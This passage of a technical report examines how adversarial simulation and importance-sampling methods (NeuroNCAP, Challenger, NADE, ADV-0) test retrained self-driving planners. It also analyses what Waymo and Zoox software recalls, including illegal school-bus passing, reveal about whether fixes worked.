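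Side scores rose by about 1.5 points for both planners, but frontal scores rose by only 0.3 for SparseDrive and 0.6 for DiffusionDrive. Frontal conflicts are harder because braking only reduces the impact speed, so the car has to steer out of the way to avoid a collision. Ljungbergh and colleagues tested a simple rule that braked for anything less than two seconds ahead. It avoided more than 90% of the stationary vehicles and none of the oncoming ones.

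SparseDrive's frontal score improved less than DiffusionDrive's, even though the generated attacks on SparseDrive included head-on approaches and those on DiffusionDrive included almost none. The lack of head-on attacks therefore may not explain DiffusionDrive's limited frontal gain.

NeuroNCAP is a strong held-out test because its attacks and renderer differ from those used in training. It is not completely independent, because its scenes and the training scenes both come from nuScenes, though from separate recordings, and the researchers had used the planners' NeuroNCAP failures to decide which part to retrain. The inserted vehicle also follows a fixed path, as CAT's attacking car does.

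Seyam and colleagues also fine-tuned each planner on the scenes made for the other. SparseDrive's collision rate still fell to 15.7%, but DiffusionDrive's fell only to 30.8%, little more than a third of the reduction it achieved with scenes made for it. Since attacks can be this specific to one planner, a tester who wanted to attack a fine-tuned planner again, as in the ARC experiment, would need to build a new surrogate from that planner.

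### Why the Challenger scores disagree

The same planners were also tested on *Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025), an open-loop test. Challenger changes the path of one car in a recorded nuScenes scene so that the car passes close to the ego vehicle without touching it, then renders new camera images. At each sampled moment, the planner produces a path for the next three seconds, and the test checks whether that path would hit anything. The ego vehicle then continues along its recorded path, whatever the planner chose.

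Seyam and colleagues used Challenger's generator to make another 50 training scenes, with the recorded drive as the path to imitate. For DiffusionDrive, the two tests rank the training methods very differently:

| Training scenes | NeuroNCAP collisions | Challenger collisions | Distance from recorded path in Challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 37.5% | 1.67% | 2.37 m |
| recovery from deviations | 34.7% | 0.86% | 1.53 m |
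| scripted vehicles | 34.3% | 0.78% | 1.38 m |
| Challenger-style | 38.8% | 0.63% | 1.22 m |
| attacks on DiffusionDrive | 19.2% | 1.02% | 1.98 m |

Challenger-style training gave the lowest collision rate on Challenger and the highest on NeuroNCAP, mainly because Challenger keeps a scene only if the recorded drive would still be safe. A planner that ignored the attacker and repeated the recorded drive exactly would have no collisions on Challenger, whereas in NeuroNCAP a car that continues as before is certain to crash.

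A planner that reacts to the attacker leaves the recorded path and loses that protection. For example, if it brakes for a car passing close by, its planned path may collide with a recorded car behind it, which cannot slow down. Challenger-style training teaches the planner to follow the recorded drive, and the training scenes come from the same generator and renderer as the test, so the planner's good score on that test is unsurprising.

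Another experiment supports this explanation. Seyam and colleagues trained DiffusionDrive on the same scripted scenes with three kinds of path to imitate. Paths from a model of ordinary driving gave the lowest collision rate on Challenger (0.78%) and the highest on NeuroNCAP (34.3%). Escape paths from the geometric search gave 1.00% on Challenger and 30.8% on NeuroNCAP. Only the paths differed, so the scenes cannot account for the reversal.

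Open-loop tests also hide errors that build up. If a planner steers slightly too far left, an open-loop test puts the car back on the recorded path before the next plan. In a closed-loop test, the car continues from where it ended up, which may be unlike any position in the planner's training data.

For SparseDrive, the disagreement is much smaller. Training on its own attacks gave the lowest collision rate on both tests, although on Challenger it beat Challenger-style training by only 0.01 points. An open-loop score may therefore agree with closed-loop results for one planner but not another, and a tester can find out only by running the closed-loop test.

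The evidence that fine-tuning preserved ordinary driving is also open-loop, so it could miss needless braking or a gradual drift out of the lane. On unaltered nuScenes recordings, the collision rate after fine-tuning stayed at 0.09% for SparseDrive and fell from 0.08% to 0.07% for DiffusionDrive.

### RiskStage and the share of adversarial data

In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) also found that open-loop and closed-loop results can favour different training. Their program reconstructs a recorded scene in 3D, adds an attacking vehicle and checks that the ego vehicle could avoid it. They fine-tuned three end-to-end planners, each with five shares of adversarial data. The 0% control trained on rendered versions of the original scenes, which separates the effect of the attacks from that of extra training.

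On RiskStage's own adversarial test set, planners fine-tuned on 100% adversarial data had open-loop collision rates of 17–20%, compared with 19–21% for the controls. This is a drop of about 2 points, or 9% to 12% in relative terms. Each result comes from a single training run, so the spread between runs is unknown. On Challenger scenes, which another team's generator made, the rates fell by 0.3 to 1.4 points.

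All three planners had their lowest collision rates on the open-loop adversarial test set when fine-tuned on 100% adversarial data, but their best closed-loop scores with 25% or 50%. The closed-loop score combines route completion with measures of safety and comfort. For the planner UniAD, it was 0.331 with the control, 0.413 with 25% adversarial data and 0.304 with 100%. A developer who chose the share by the open-loop test would have picked the 100% version of UniAD, which scored below the control in the closed-loop test. Ten closed-loop scenarios are too few to establish the best share. Choosing it still requires a closed-loop test, followed by a final test on scenarios not used to make the choice.

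## From adversarial tests to collision rates in ordinary traffic: NADE and ADV-0

None of the tests of fine-tuned planners gives a collision rate for ordinary traffic, because the designers of each test chose how often attacks occur. Simulating ordinary traffic would give that rate directly, but crashes are so rare that measuring it can take millions of simulated miles. Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021), in *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, found a way to get the ordinary rate from adversarial runs. In their test environment, NADE, most cars behave as recorded drivers do and a few turn adversarial at chosen moments. The researchers then weight each crash by how likely its manoeuvres are in real traffic.

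### Weighting each crash

Let P(x) be the probability of episode x in ordinary traffic, and let C(x) be 1 if the ego vehicle crashes in that episode and 0 otherwise. An adversarial test produces the same episode with a different probability, q(x). Multiplying and dividing by q(x) leaves the crash rate unchanged:

crash rate = Σ P(x) C(x) = Σ q(x) × [P(x)/q(x)] × C(x)

The right-hand side is an average over adversarial episodes, so a tester can run n of them and calculate

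estimated crash rate = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ Cᵢ, where wᵢ = P(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Statisticians call this importance sampling. In the three-manoeuvre example from the first section, the adversary keeps its lane in 10% of episodes, compared with 98.9% in ordinary traffic, so those episodes have a weight of 98.9/10 = 9.89. The weight is 0.1/80 = 0.00125 for cut-ins and 1/10 = 0.1 for hard braking. The table shows the expected number of crashes in 1,000 adversarial episodes.

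| The other car | Weight | Naïve: crashes | Naïve: weighted | Retrained: crashes | Retrained: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| keeps its lane | 9.89 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.98 |
| cuts in | 0.00125 | 240 | 0.30 | 16 | 0.02 |
| brakes hard | 0.1 | 10 | 1.00 | 15 | 1.50 |
| total | | 250 | 1.30 | 31.2 | 3.50 |

Dividing the weighted totals by 1,000 gives collision rates in ordinary traffic of 0.13% and 0.35%, so the weighting reverses the ranking from the adversarial test.

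The estimate is unbiased as long as q(x) is above zero for every episode that can occur in traffic and end in a crash. Unbiased means that the estimate's average over many repetitions of the test equals the true rate. If the adversary never kept its lane, the test could not produce the retrained policy's rear-end crashes, and running more episodes would bring the estimate closer to 0.15% instead of 0.35%.

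### How NADE chooses its moments

A longer drive involves many decisions by many cars, and its weight is the product of P/q over all those decisions. If a test altered every decision, the weights would vary so much between episodes that the estimate would be useless. NADE alters only a few decisions, and for the rest P equals q, so the ratio is 1.

Feng and colleagues built their model of ordinary traffic from two University of Michigan projects that recorded everyday driving. Once a second, each simulated car either changes lane (left or right) or picks one of 31 accelerations between −4 and 2 m/s². It picks each action as often as the recorded drivers did in a similar situation.

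NADE then calculates the criticality of each action open to each nearby car:

criticality = probability of the action in ordinary traffic × probability that it leads to a crash

The second factor depends on the policy under test, whose workings the tester may not know. NADE therefore predicts it with a surrogate, a simple driver model that stands in for the policy. The surrogate combines the IDM car-following formula with a lane-changing rule called MOBIL. The car with the highest total criticality becomes the adversary for that second, and NADE draws its action from the probabilities

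q = ε × P + (1 − ε) × criticality/total criticality

If no car has an action with a predicted risk of a crash, they all drive normally.

Setting ε above zero keeps every action in the traffic model possible, which satisfies the condition for an unbiased estimate. It also limits the weights. Since q is at least ε × P, the ratio P/q for a single action cannot exceed 1/ε, which is 2 when ε is 0.5. The ratios still multiply over a drive, so three altered actions could give a weight of up to 8.

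### Speed-ups and checks

Feng and colleagues tested two highway policies, one built from IDM and MOBIL and one trained by reinforcement learning. Each test was a 400-metre drive. The table shows how many tests it took to bring the margin of error down to 30% of the estimated crash rate.

| | IDM and MOBIL | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per crash in ordinary traffic | 513,000 | 1,540,000 |
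| Tests in ordinary simulation | 43.9 million | 141 million |
| Tests in NADE | 87,400 | 23,200 |
| Speed-up | about 500 times | about 6,000 times |

NADE altered less than 2% of the nearby cars' actions, but the reinforcement learning policy crashed in 4.6% of its NADE tests, nearly 300,000 times its rate in ordinary traffic. The speed-up is much smaller than that because the crashes have different weights. If the weights had been equal, well under 1,000 tests would have been enough.

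The crash rates from NADE agreed with those from ordinary simulation for both policies. For the reinforcement learning policy, Feng and colleagues also compared five types of crash, such as the ego vehicle hitting the car ahead or being hit from behind. The weighted rates matched for each type, within the 30% precision. Matching each type is a stronger check than matching the total, because an excess of one type could hide a shortage of another in the total.

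But a 30% margin is too wide for most before-and-after tests. If retraining cut the crash rate by 25%, the margin on the difference would be about 37% of the original rate, so the tester could not confirm the improvement. Halving the margin takes about four times as many tests. That is practical in NADE, but ordinary simulation would need hundreds of millions of tests.

*Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Nature, 2023), the successor to NADE, trains neural networks to control the surrounding cars. Ordinary reinforcement learning struggles with this task because almost every moment of a drive is uneventful and gives the network no information about crashes. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Yang, Bai and colleagues, 2024) describes the remedy in a simpler version of the method. The program starts from critical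 situations, deletes the uncritical steps and joins up the rest, so that the learning signal from a crash passes directly to the decisions that led to it.

According to Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023), the method makes testing thousands of times faster and can reduce the miles required by 99.99%. The researchers drove real automated cars on an urban and a highway test track while the software surrounded them with simulated traffic. A developer could therefore use the method to test a retrained policy with the vehicle's real brakes and steering, without risking a collision with another car.

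### When retraining changes how the car fails

Feng and colleagues suggest building the surrogate from the test results of an earlier version of the software. In a before-and-after test, that version is the naïve policy, so the surrogate will direct the adversary towards failures that retraining may have removed.

The cost appears in the variance of the estimate. For one episode, it is

variance = Σ P(x) w(x) C(x) − (crash rate)²

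In ordinary traffic every weight is 1. An adversarial test has a lower variance if most crashes carry small weights, and a higher one if a common kind of crash carries a large weight. The number of episodes needed for a given precision is proportional to this variance. For the three-manoeuvre example, the formula gives these numbers relative to a test in ordinary traffic:

| How the adversary chooses | Naïve policy | Retrained policy |
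|---|---|---|
| training adversary's shares | 1/13 as many | 5.7 times as many |
| NADE's formula, naïve policy as surrogate, ε = 0.5 | 1/49 as many | 1.1 times as many |

More than half of the retrained policy's crashes in ordinary traffic happen when the other car keeps its lane, which the training adversary rarely does. Using ε = 0.5 limits the weight of these crashes to 2, which prevents most of the damage to the collision-rate estimate, but the retrained policy still needs at least as much testing as it would in ordinary traffic.

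An estimate from a small sample can also look much more precise than it is. In 1,000 episodes with the training adversary, the retrained policy has an 82% chance of having no rear-end crashes. The tester would then typically calculate a rate of 0.15% ± 0.08%, compared with 0.13% ± 0.06% for the naïve policy, and conclude that the two are about equally safe. A single rear-end crash would raise the estimate to about 1.1%. The estimate is right on average, but hardly any individual test would give a result near the true rate of 0.35%.

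The same thing could happen in NADE. Suppose that retraining gave the reinforcement learning policy a new kind of crash, as frequent as all its old crashes combined, in situations that the surrogate predicts are safe. NADE would leave those situations unaltered, so the new crashes would be as rare as in ordinary traffic, about one in 6 million tests. The 23,200 tests that were enough before would have a 0.4% chance of including one, so the tester would almost certainly miss that the crash rate had doubled.

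Yang and colleagues confirm that NADE can underestimate the crash rate when some situations are unsafe for the tested vehicle but not for the surrogate. They use several surrogates and adjust how much each one counts as results come in, giving most attention to situations where the predicted and observed risks differ. In simulated overtaking, this method took fewer tests than either NADE or ordinary simulation.

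The natural choice for a before-and-after test is to build one surrogate from each policy. In the example, the retrained policy still needs about four fifths of the ordinary number of episodes, because the rear-end crashes depend on the car behind and this adversary controls only the car in the next lane. To reduce the number further, the test would have to alter the behaviour of both cars.

Testers can also check how much a few large weights dominate a result by calculating

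effective number of crashes = (Σ w)² / Σ w²

where the sums run over the crashes in the test. If the retrained policy had one rear-end crash, 16 crashes after cut-ins and 15 after hard braking, these 32 crashes would be worth only 1.3 equally weighted ones. This check cannot reveal a kind of crash that has not yet occurred, so a tester should also run some episodes in unaltered traffic, especially ones where the naïve policy had no trouble.

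### Errors in the traffic model

The weights convert adversarial results into rates for the traffic model, which may differ from real traffic. In the example, the retrained policy is safer if cut-ins make up more than about 0.9% of encounters. If their share were 1% in real traffic but 0.1% in the model, the tester would wrongly conclude that retraining had made the car less safe, and running more episodes would make that wrong conclusion look more certain.

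Errors also multiply within an episode. If a crash requires three unusual actions and the model gives each one twice its real probability, the crash gets eight times its proper weight.

Feng and colleagues checked their traffic model by comparing its speeds and gaps between cars with the recordings, and both matched closely. But this mainly tests everyday driving. The data contain about 14,000 lane changes, few of which can have been dangerous, and the model assigns zero probability to any action that no recorded driver took in a given situation. The simulated cars also never brake harder than 4 m/s², so the model leaves out emergency stops. It covers only highways in daylight and dry weather, and does not test whether the ego vehicle's sensors detect the other cars.

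Some errors in the model matter less when comparing two policies than when estimating a single crash rate. If the model makes all crashes twice as common as they are, both policies' rates double and the percentage change stays the same. But the percentage change can be wrong when retraining replaces one kind of crash with another, because the model may be accurate for one kind and not the other. Testers can repeat the calculation with different frequencies for the least certain manoeuvres without running new episodes, because only the weights change.

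### ADV-0: an attacker tied to a traffic model

ADV-0, the training method in *Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving*, also makes harmful manoeuvres more common than they are in traffic, but it uses them to improve the policy. The driver tries to maximise its total reward J, and the attacker tries to minimise it without straying too far from realistic driving. For a given driver, the best attacker picks path Y in scene X with probability

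P(attack path Y) = (1/Z) × P(Y in ordinary traffic) × e^(−J(Y)/τ)

Here J(Y) is the driver's expected reward against that path, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The temperature τ controls how strongly the attacker favours harmful paths.

Suppose the naïve policy in the three-manoeuvre example receives a reward of 1 for a safe episode and 0 for a crash. Its expected reward is then 1 if the other car keeps its lane, 0.7 if it cuts in and 0.9 if it brakes. The attacker raises the share of cut-ins from 0.1% to 1.9% with τ = 0.1, and to 95% with τ = 0.03. NADE's formula is similar, but it multiplies each manoeuvre's ordinary probability by the chance of a crash. Since ADV-0 uses the whole reward, its attacker also learns to force the car off its route or leave it stuck at a junction.

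In practice, as in CAT, a network proposes several paths and the program compares each with the driver's recent drives through the scene. Unlike CAT, the program uses this comparison to estimate the driver's reward, not just the risk of a collision. These estimates had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the actual rewards. The program then picks a path at random, favouring those with a low estimated reward. It also trains the network on pairs of paths to prefer the one that is worse for the driver, while a penalty keeps the network close to a frozen copy of the original. A temperature setting controls how random the choice of path is, and 0.1 gave the best policies. Near zero, the program always picked the worst available path for the driver, who learned less, while at 5 the chosen paths were too mild to expose many failures.

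### What the lower bound guarantees

ADV-0 does not use weights to calculate a crash rate for ordinary traffic. Instead, the paper proves a lower bound on the reward that a policy will earn in the real world:

J(real) ≥ J(attack) − [√2 × γV/(1 − γ)] × √D

V is the largest possible total reward, and γ is the discount factor. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the attacker's paths differ from the traffic model's. If D is zero, the attacker drives like ordinary traffic, so the policy earns the same reward against the attacker as it does in ordinary traffic.

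The proof assumes that rewards are bounded and that the other cars' paths and the ego vehicle's action fully determine what happens next. It also assumes that the traffic model accurately copies the real world, which the paper calls a strong but necessary assumption for data-driven simulation. That assumption is a particular problem for rare events. A collection of dangerous situations differs from ordinary traffic by design, so the bound would need a further penalty for that difference.

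At realistic values, the bound guarantees nothing. The paper reports a "KL drift" of 0.27 after 2 million training steps and uses a discount factor of 0.99 when it scores planned paths. If these are the values of D and γ, the penalty is

√2 × 0.99/0.01 × √0.27 × V ≈ 73V

The total reward can never fall below −V, so the bound guarantees nothing if the penalty is 2V or more. With V = 50, roughly the average reward of the ADV-0 policies on unaltered recordings, the bound would guarantee a real-world reward of at least about −3,600. The penalty would fall below 2V only if the divergence were below about 0.0002, less than a thousandth of the reported value. The paper's version of the bound for safety costs guarantees nothing either, because its penalty is likewise about 73 times the largest possible total cost.

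The bound is so loose partly because it adds up a possible error at every time step. ADV-0's attacker chooses just one path per episode, so a simpler calculation gives a tighter limit:

crash rate in ordinary traffic ≤ crash rate under attack + √(D/2)

With D = 0.27, the added term is 37 percentage points. ADV-0's policies crashed in 28.9% of episodes under its own attacks, so this would guarantee a rate below about 66% in the modelled traffic, which is far too high a limit to be useful. Both calculations also understate how far the attacks are from ordinary traffic, because D describes the paths that the network proposes, and the program then favours the most harmful of these.

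Even a tight bound on the retrained policy would not show that it had improved, since the naïve policy might do better than the bound. Importance sampling would be more useful. The fine-tuned network and its frozen copy both give each path a probability, so a tester could draw paths from a mixture of the two, as NADE does with ε, and weight the crashes to correct for the sampling. Testing both policies this way would estimate the change in collision rate, although the estimate would still depend on the traffic model.

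### Unseen attacks and ordinary recordings

The experiments are better evidence for ADV-0 than the bound is. The paper's cross-test of six learning algorithms, cited earlier for its CAT and rule-based results, also included policies trained with ADV-0. The table shows average crash rates in recorded Waymo scenes with and without attacks. The naïve policies are those trained without an adversary.

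| Test | No adversary | CAT-trained | ADV-0-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered recordings | 20.9% | 18.3% | 15.9% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 37.4% | 33.2% | 28.9% |
| CAT attacks | 36.8% | 31.3% | 27.1% |
| SAGE attacks | 33.9% | 30.7% | 26.3% |
| rule-based attacks | 31.0% | 26.1% | 21.7% |

ADV-0 training reduced crashes by 8.5 points under its own attacks and by an average of 8.9 points under the three attacks it had not trained against. The gain therefore does not depend on testing the policy with the same generator it trained against, which was the problem the SAGE cross-test revealed. The trained policies also covered more of the route on the unaltered recordings (74% compared with 69%), so they did not avoid crashes by driving less.

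On the recordings, the crash rate fell by an average of 5 percentage points, but the drop varied widely between algorithms. It was 8.7 points with SAC and only 0.3 points, from 18.0% to 17.7%, with GRPO. A developer who uses one of these algorithms needs the result for that algorithm, because the average may be far from it.

The paper also took two existing planners, PlanTF and SMART, and fine-tuned them with ADV-0, which makes this a direct before-and-after test:

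| Test | PlanTF before | PlanTF after | SMART before | SMART after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unaltered recordings | 22.0% | 19.9% | 25.5% | 23.0% |
| ADV-0 attacks | 42.0% | 29.3% | 46.0% | 34.0% |
| CAT attacks | 38.5% | 27.3% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| SAGE attacks | 40.7% | 30.5% | 44.8% | 35.2% |
| rule-based attacks | 35.2% | 24.6% | 38.4% | 29.2% |

The paper reports that crashes fell by 26% for PlanTF and 23% for SMART after fine-tuning. These figures are averages over five equally weighted tests, four of which involve attacks. On the unaltered recordings, crashes fell by about 10% for each planner, or 2.1 and 2.5 percentage points. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over five runs, the margins of error are about 3.4 and 3.6 points, so either fall could be due to chance. The planners clearly improved under attack, including unfamiliar attacks, but the experiment does not establish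 that fine-tuning made them safer in unaltered traffic.

### Recorded rare events

The paper tested the policies on dangerous situations that no generator had made, using held-out Waymo scenes from four categories. Scenes in the first category have a time to collision below 0.4 seconds. Those in the second have a post-encroachment time below one second, meaning that one road user reaches a spot less than a second after another has left it. The third category contains very hard braking or jerk, and the fourth contains unusual paths.

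In the main version of this test, where the other cars could react to the ego vehicle, the near-miss rate was 63% for policies trained with ADV-0, 83% for those trained with CAT and 90% for those trained without an adversary. When the other cars followed their recorded paths instead, the rates were 61%, 75% and 85%. With reacting traffic, the average minimum time to collision was 0.99 seconds for the ADV-0 policies and 0.59 seconds for those trained without an adversary, and the ADV-0 policies also drove more smoothly.

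These results suggest that the training carries over to hazards that human drivers created. However, the paper defines a near miss as dangerous proximity without a collision, so a policy could lower its near-miss rate by crashing more often. The paper doesn't report collision rates or route completion for these scenes, which would show whether the ADV-0 policies avoided the danger and kept driving. More frequent crashes are an unlikely explanation, though, because these policies crashed less in the other tests. Still, an average minimum of 0.99 seconds is at the low end of the thresholds that researchers use to identify conflicts, so even the best of these policies often came very close to a collision.

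## Software updates on public roads: Waymo and Zoox recalls

Once a policy is in service, the developer can test a fix in ordinary traffic, without a traffic model or an invented adversary, by updating the fleet and comparing what happens before and after. In the United States, some of these fixes are on public record because companies file recall reports on safety defects with the regulator, NHTSA. In the three recalls below, the company had already installed the new software when it filed, so no car had to go back to a garage. The companies do not state whether they retrained a network or changed the software in some other way, but the same comparison applies in either case.

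### One towed truck, hit twice

On 11 December 2023, a tow truck in Phoenix was pulling a pickup backwards and at an angle, so the pickup stuck out into the next lane. A Waymo car approaching from behind wrongly predicted the pickup's path and hit it. The tow truck drove on, and several minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. Both collisions were at low relative speed and injured nobody. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), Waymo updated all 444 affected cars between 20 December and 12 January, and filed the recall in February.

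In that report, Waymo wrote only that it had "developed and evaluated" the update. KERO's *Waymo issues recall after two self driving cars hit the same truck* quotes a company blog post about "rigorously testing, and validating a fix". Neither account names a test or gives a result.

The two collisions are one piece of evidence, because vehicles running the same software hit the same truck both times. The recalled software had been in use since March 2022, so this was the only known event of its kind in almost 21 months of driving. Waymo's later recalls over school buses, flooded roads and construction zones concern other faults.

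Suppose that no Waymo car has hit a towed vehicle in this way since. If the update had changed nothing, and the chance of such an event per mile had stayed the same, the wait for the next event would be as likely to be longer than the first wait as shorter. The fleet would therefore have a 50% chance of driving the same distance again without an event. More generally,

chance of no event in k times the original mileage = 1/(1 + k)

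To bring that chance down to 5%, the fleet has to drive 19 times the original distance. It may have driven that far by now, since NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about two million miles a week in October 2025. But the mileage matters less than how many badly towed vehicles the cars have met, and Waymo has not published that number. Running both versions of the software on the two recorded encounters, and on many variations of them, would reveal more than years of waiting.

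### Four days from diagnosis to clearance

The Zoox recall concerns cars that edge out of a driveway towards the robotaxi's lane and then stop, an uncertain manoeuvre much like the one in the first section. At speeds above 40 mph, Zoox's software could predict with too much confidence that the car would keep going. It then planned its path around that prediction and could not respond in time when the car stopped. On 8 April 2025, an empty Zoox robotaxi collided with a passenger car in Las Vegas, without injuring anyone.

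NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) contains Zoox's account of the next nine days. The company first stopped all its driverless cars. On 10 April, it concluded from simulation and analysis that the fault occurred only above 40 mph, and resumed driverless service on slower roads. By 11 April, it had found the root cause and developed an update, which it began testing in simulation and on test vehicles with drivers. The update passed Zoox's safety clearance process on 15 April and was on all affected vehicles by 17 April. Zoox filed the recall, which covered 270 vehicles, on 1 May.

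This is more detail than Waymo gave about the pickup, but Zoox does not state how many scenarios it ran, what counted as a pass or how the old software performed in the same scenarios. Four days is enough time to run many simulated drives, but probably not enough for test vehicles to meet many cars that creep out of a driveway and stop.

Braking whenever a car edges forward, the simplest fix, could bring back an earlier fault. In March 2025, Zoox filed a recall because its software sometimes predicted collisions that were not going to happen and braked too hard. In its investigation of the braking, NHTSA linked Zoox's vehicles to four collisions, three with injuries. A test of the driveway fix therefore needs to include cars that creep forward and stop well short of the lane, with traffic behind the robotaxi, and to count needless braking.

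Nothing in Zoox's later recalls suggests that the driveway fault came back. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E037* (2025) concerns losing track of a person lying beside a stationary or very slow vehicle, and its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) concerns heavy smoke. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) concerns vehicles that crossed lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. This lane-crossing recall covers software on the road from 13 March to 18 December 2025, so the April update passed Zoox's clearance process with the lane-crossing fault still in it.

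### Fifty events before and 25 after

When there are several events on each side of an update, a tester can compare rates. The rate is the number of events divided by the miles driven, and the approximate 95% interval for the ratio of the new rate to the old one is

ratio × e^(±1.96 √(1/a + 1/b))

where a and b are the numbers of events before and after. The formula assumes independent events, which is another reason to count the towed pickup once. Mileage affects the precision only by producing more events. If a fleet has four collisions before an update and two after it, over equal mileage, the rate has halved, but the interval runs from 0.09 to 2.7. The true change could be a fall of 91% or nearly a tripling.

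For an 80% chance of confirming a real halving, the expected numbers of events have to satisfy

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (1/a + 1/b) = (ln 2)²

If the event rate halves and mileage is equal, the count before the update (a) is twice the count after it (b), so b = 7.85 × 1.5/0.48, or about 25. The tester therefore needs about 50 events before the update and 25 after it. With exactly those counts, the interval for the ratio would run from 0.31 to 0.81. Confirming a fall of a fifth would take far more data, about 355 events before and 284 after.

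No company should wait for 50 collisions of one kind before fixing the cause, and Waymo and Zoox both acted within days of the first. Collision counts from public roads can therefore rarely prove that a specific fix worked. The school-bus recall provides a better test because the events were frequent and continued after the update.

### An update that made cars pass school buses

In the United States, drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. The bus is standing still, so this case is more about a road rule than an unpredictable manoeuvre, but a prediction error still caused the fault.

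Waymo's software includes features that keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After the update, the software sometimes treated a Waymo car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction and drove it on to clear the road. The update caused this new failure, which is the kind a paired test can reveal. Waymo's collision avoidance scenarios could easily miss it, because they start with another road user creating a conflict, and a car can pass a bus without hitting anyone.

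Waymo traced the cause in October and installed a fix in stages between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles. Waymo cites only one test in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a "successful validation", and gives no details. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), the company believed its cars were now better than human drivers in this situation.

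Austin ISD, the school district in Austin, Texas, disagreed. In its letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district counted 19 violations since August, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. Those five are weak evidence against the fix. The count ended on 14 November, according to FOX 7 Austin's *VIDEO: Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*, so all five happened while some cars may still have had the old software.

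The later violations are harder to dismiss. FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school* reports one on 1 December, involving a bus that had been stopped with its lights flashing for nearly a minute. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* lists four more, on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the federal accident investigator, adds another on 14 January.

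| Period | Violations in Austin | Weeks | Per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August – 4 November, before the fix | 14 | 11.1 | 1.3 |
| 5 – 17 November, during installation | 5 | 1.9 | 2.7 |
| 18 November – 14 January, after the fix | 6 | 8.3 | 0.7 |

The weekly rate fell by 42%, but the interval runs from a fall of 78% to a rise of 50%. School holidays also took up part of the last period. If they took up three weeks, the rate was 1.1 per school week, a fall of only 10%. These counts can't show whether the fix worked.

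### Violations with different causes

In the 12 January violation, the Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, a human agent, answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out, as did five other vehicles. The November fix could not have prevented this, because the error was in the agent's answer rather than the car's prediction.

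Some earlier violations probably had other causes too. Atlanta's schools counted nine violations since May 2025 (Education Week, 2026), a period that began three months before the faulty release. Waymo linked only 12 citations to the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, but Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then.

A tester therefore has to check separately whether the update completely removed the fault and whether the whole service, including its remote staff, still passes stopped buses. The tester could check the first by running both versions on recorded bus encounters. The second is what matters to a child crossing the road, and only the total count of violations measures it.

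On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the school bus software fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after Waymo had finished installing the fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that the total number of incidents is confidential and quotes Waymo as saying it has received no citations since March.

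The fix could have lowered the weekly rate of incidents even if most of them happened after it. About 13 weeks passed between the August release and the end of the installation, and almost a year between the end of the installation and the query. If half the incidents fell in each period, the weekly rate dropped by three quarters. But if the incidents stopped at the end of February, as Waymo's statement about citations suggests, the later half fell within about 15 weeks, and the rate over those weeks was at most about 15% lower than before the fix.

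The lack of reported incidents since March is more informative than the lack of them after the towed-pickup fix, because violations had been frequent. At 0.7 violations a week, Austin would have less than a 5% chance of going five weeks without one. Several months of school without a violation would be strong evidence that something had improved, but the cause could be newer software, better remote assistance or different routes. Waymo's statement also covers only citations, which depend on someone noticing the violation and issuing a ticket.

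### Changes in routes, fleet and reporting

The natural denominator for these violations is the number of times a Waymo car met a stopped school bus. In its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked for that number for every vehicle, along with the software version in each incident. A tester could use both to calculate violations per encounter for each version, but neither set of figures is public.

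Comparisons with human drivers also need to account for how many stopped buses each driver encounters. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that Travis Pickford, assistant chief of the school district's police, said ticketed drivers tend not to reoffend but "the Waymos were not learning". About 98% of the drivers ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket. But one driver encounters few stopped buses, while Waymo's policy drives a whole fleet past them. Someone who encounters two more buses that semester, with a 1% chance of illegally passing each, has about a 98% chance of avoiding a second ticket without having learned anything. Waymo's belief that its cars outperform human drivers is equally hard to check without encounter counts.

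Fleet growth makes raw counts misleading. The pickup recall covered 444 Waymo vehicles in February 2024, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covered 672 four months later, and the bus recall covered 3,067. Dividing by miles corrects for this only if the new miles resemble the old ones, and companies often change where they drive in response to a fault. Zoox briefly kept its driverless cars off faster roads. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps after cars drove into standing water, as NHTSA recorded in 2026. It also restricted freeway driving because of a problem with closed construction zones, according to another NHTSA notice. In both Waymo cases, the software remedy was still in development.

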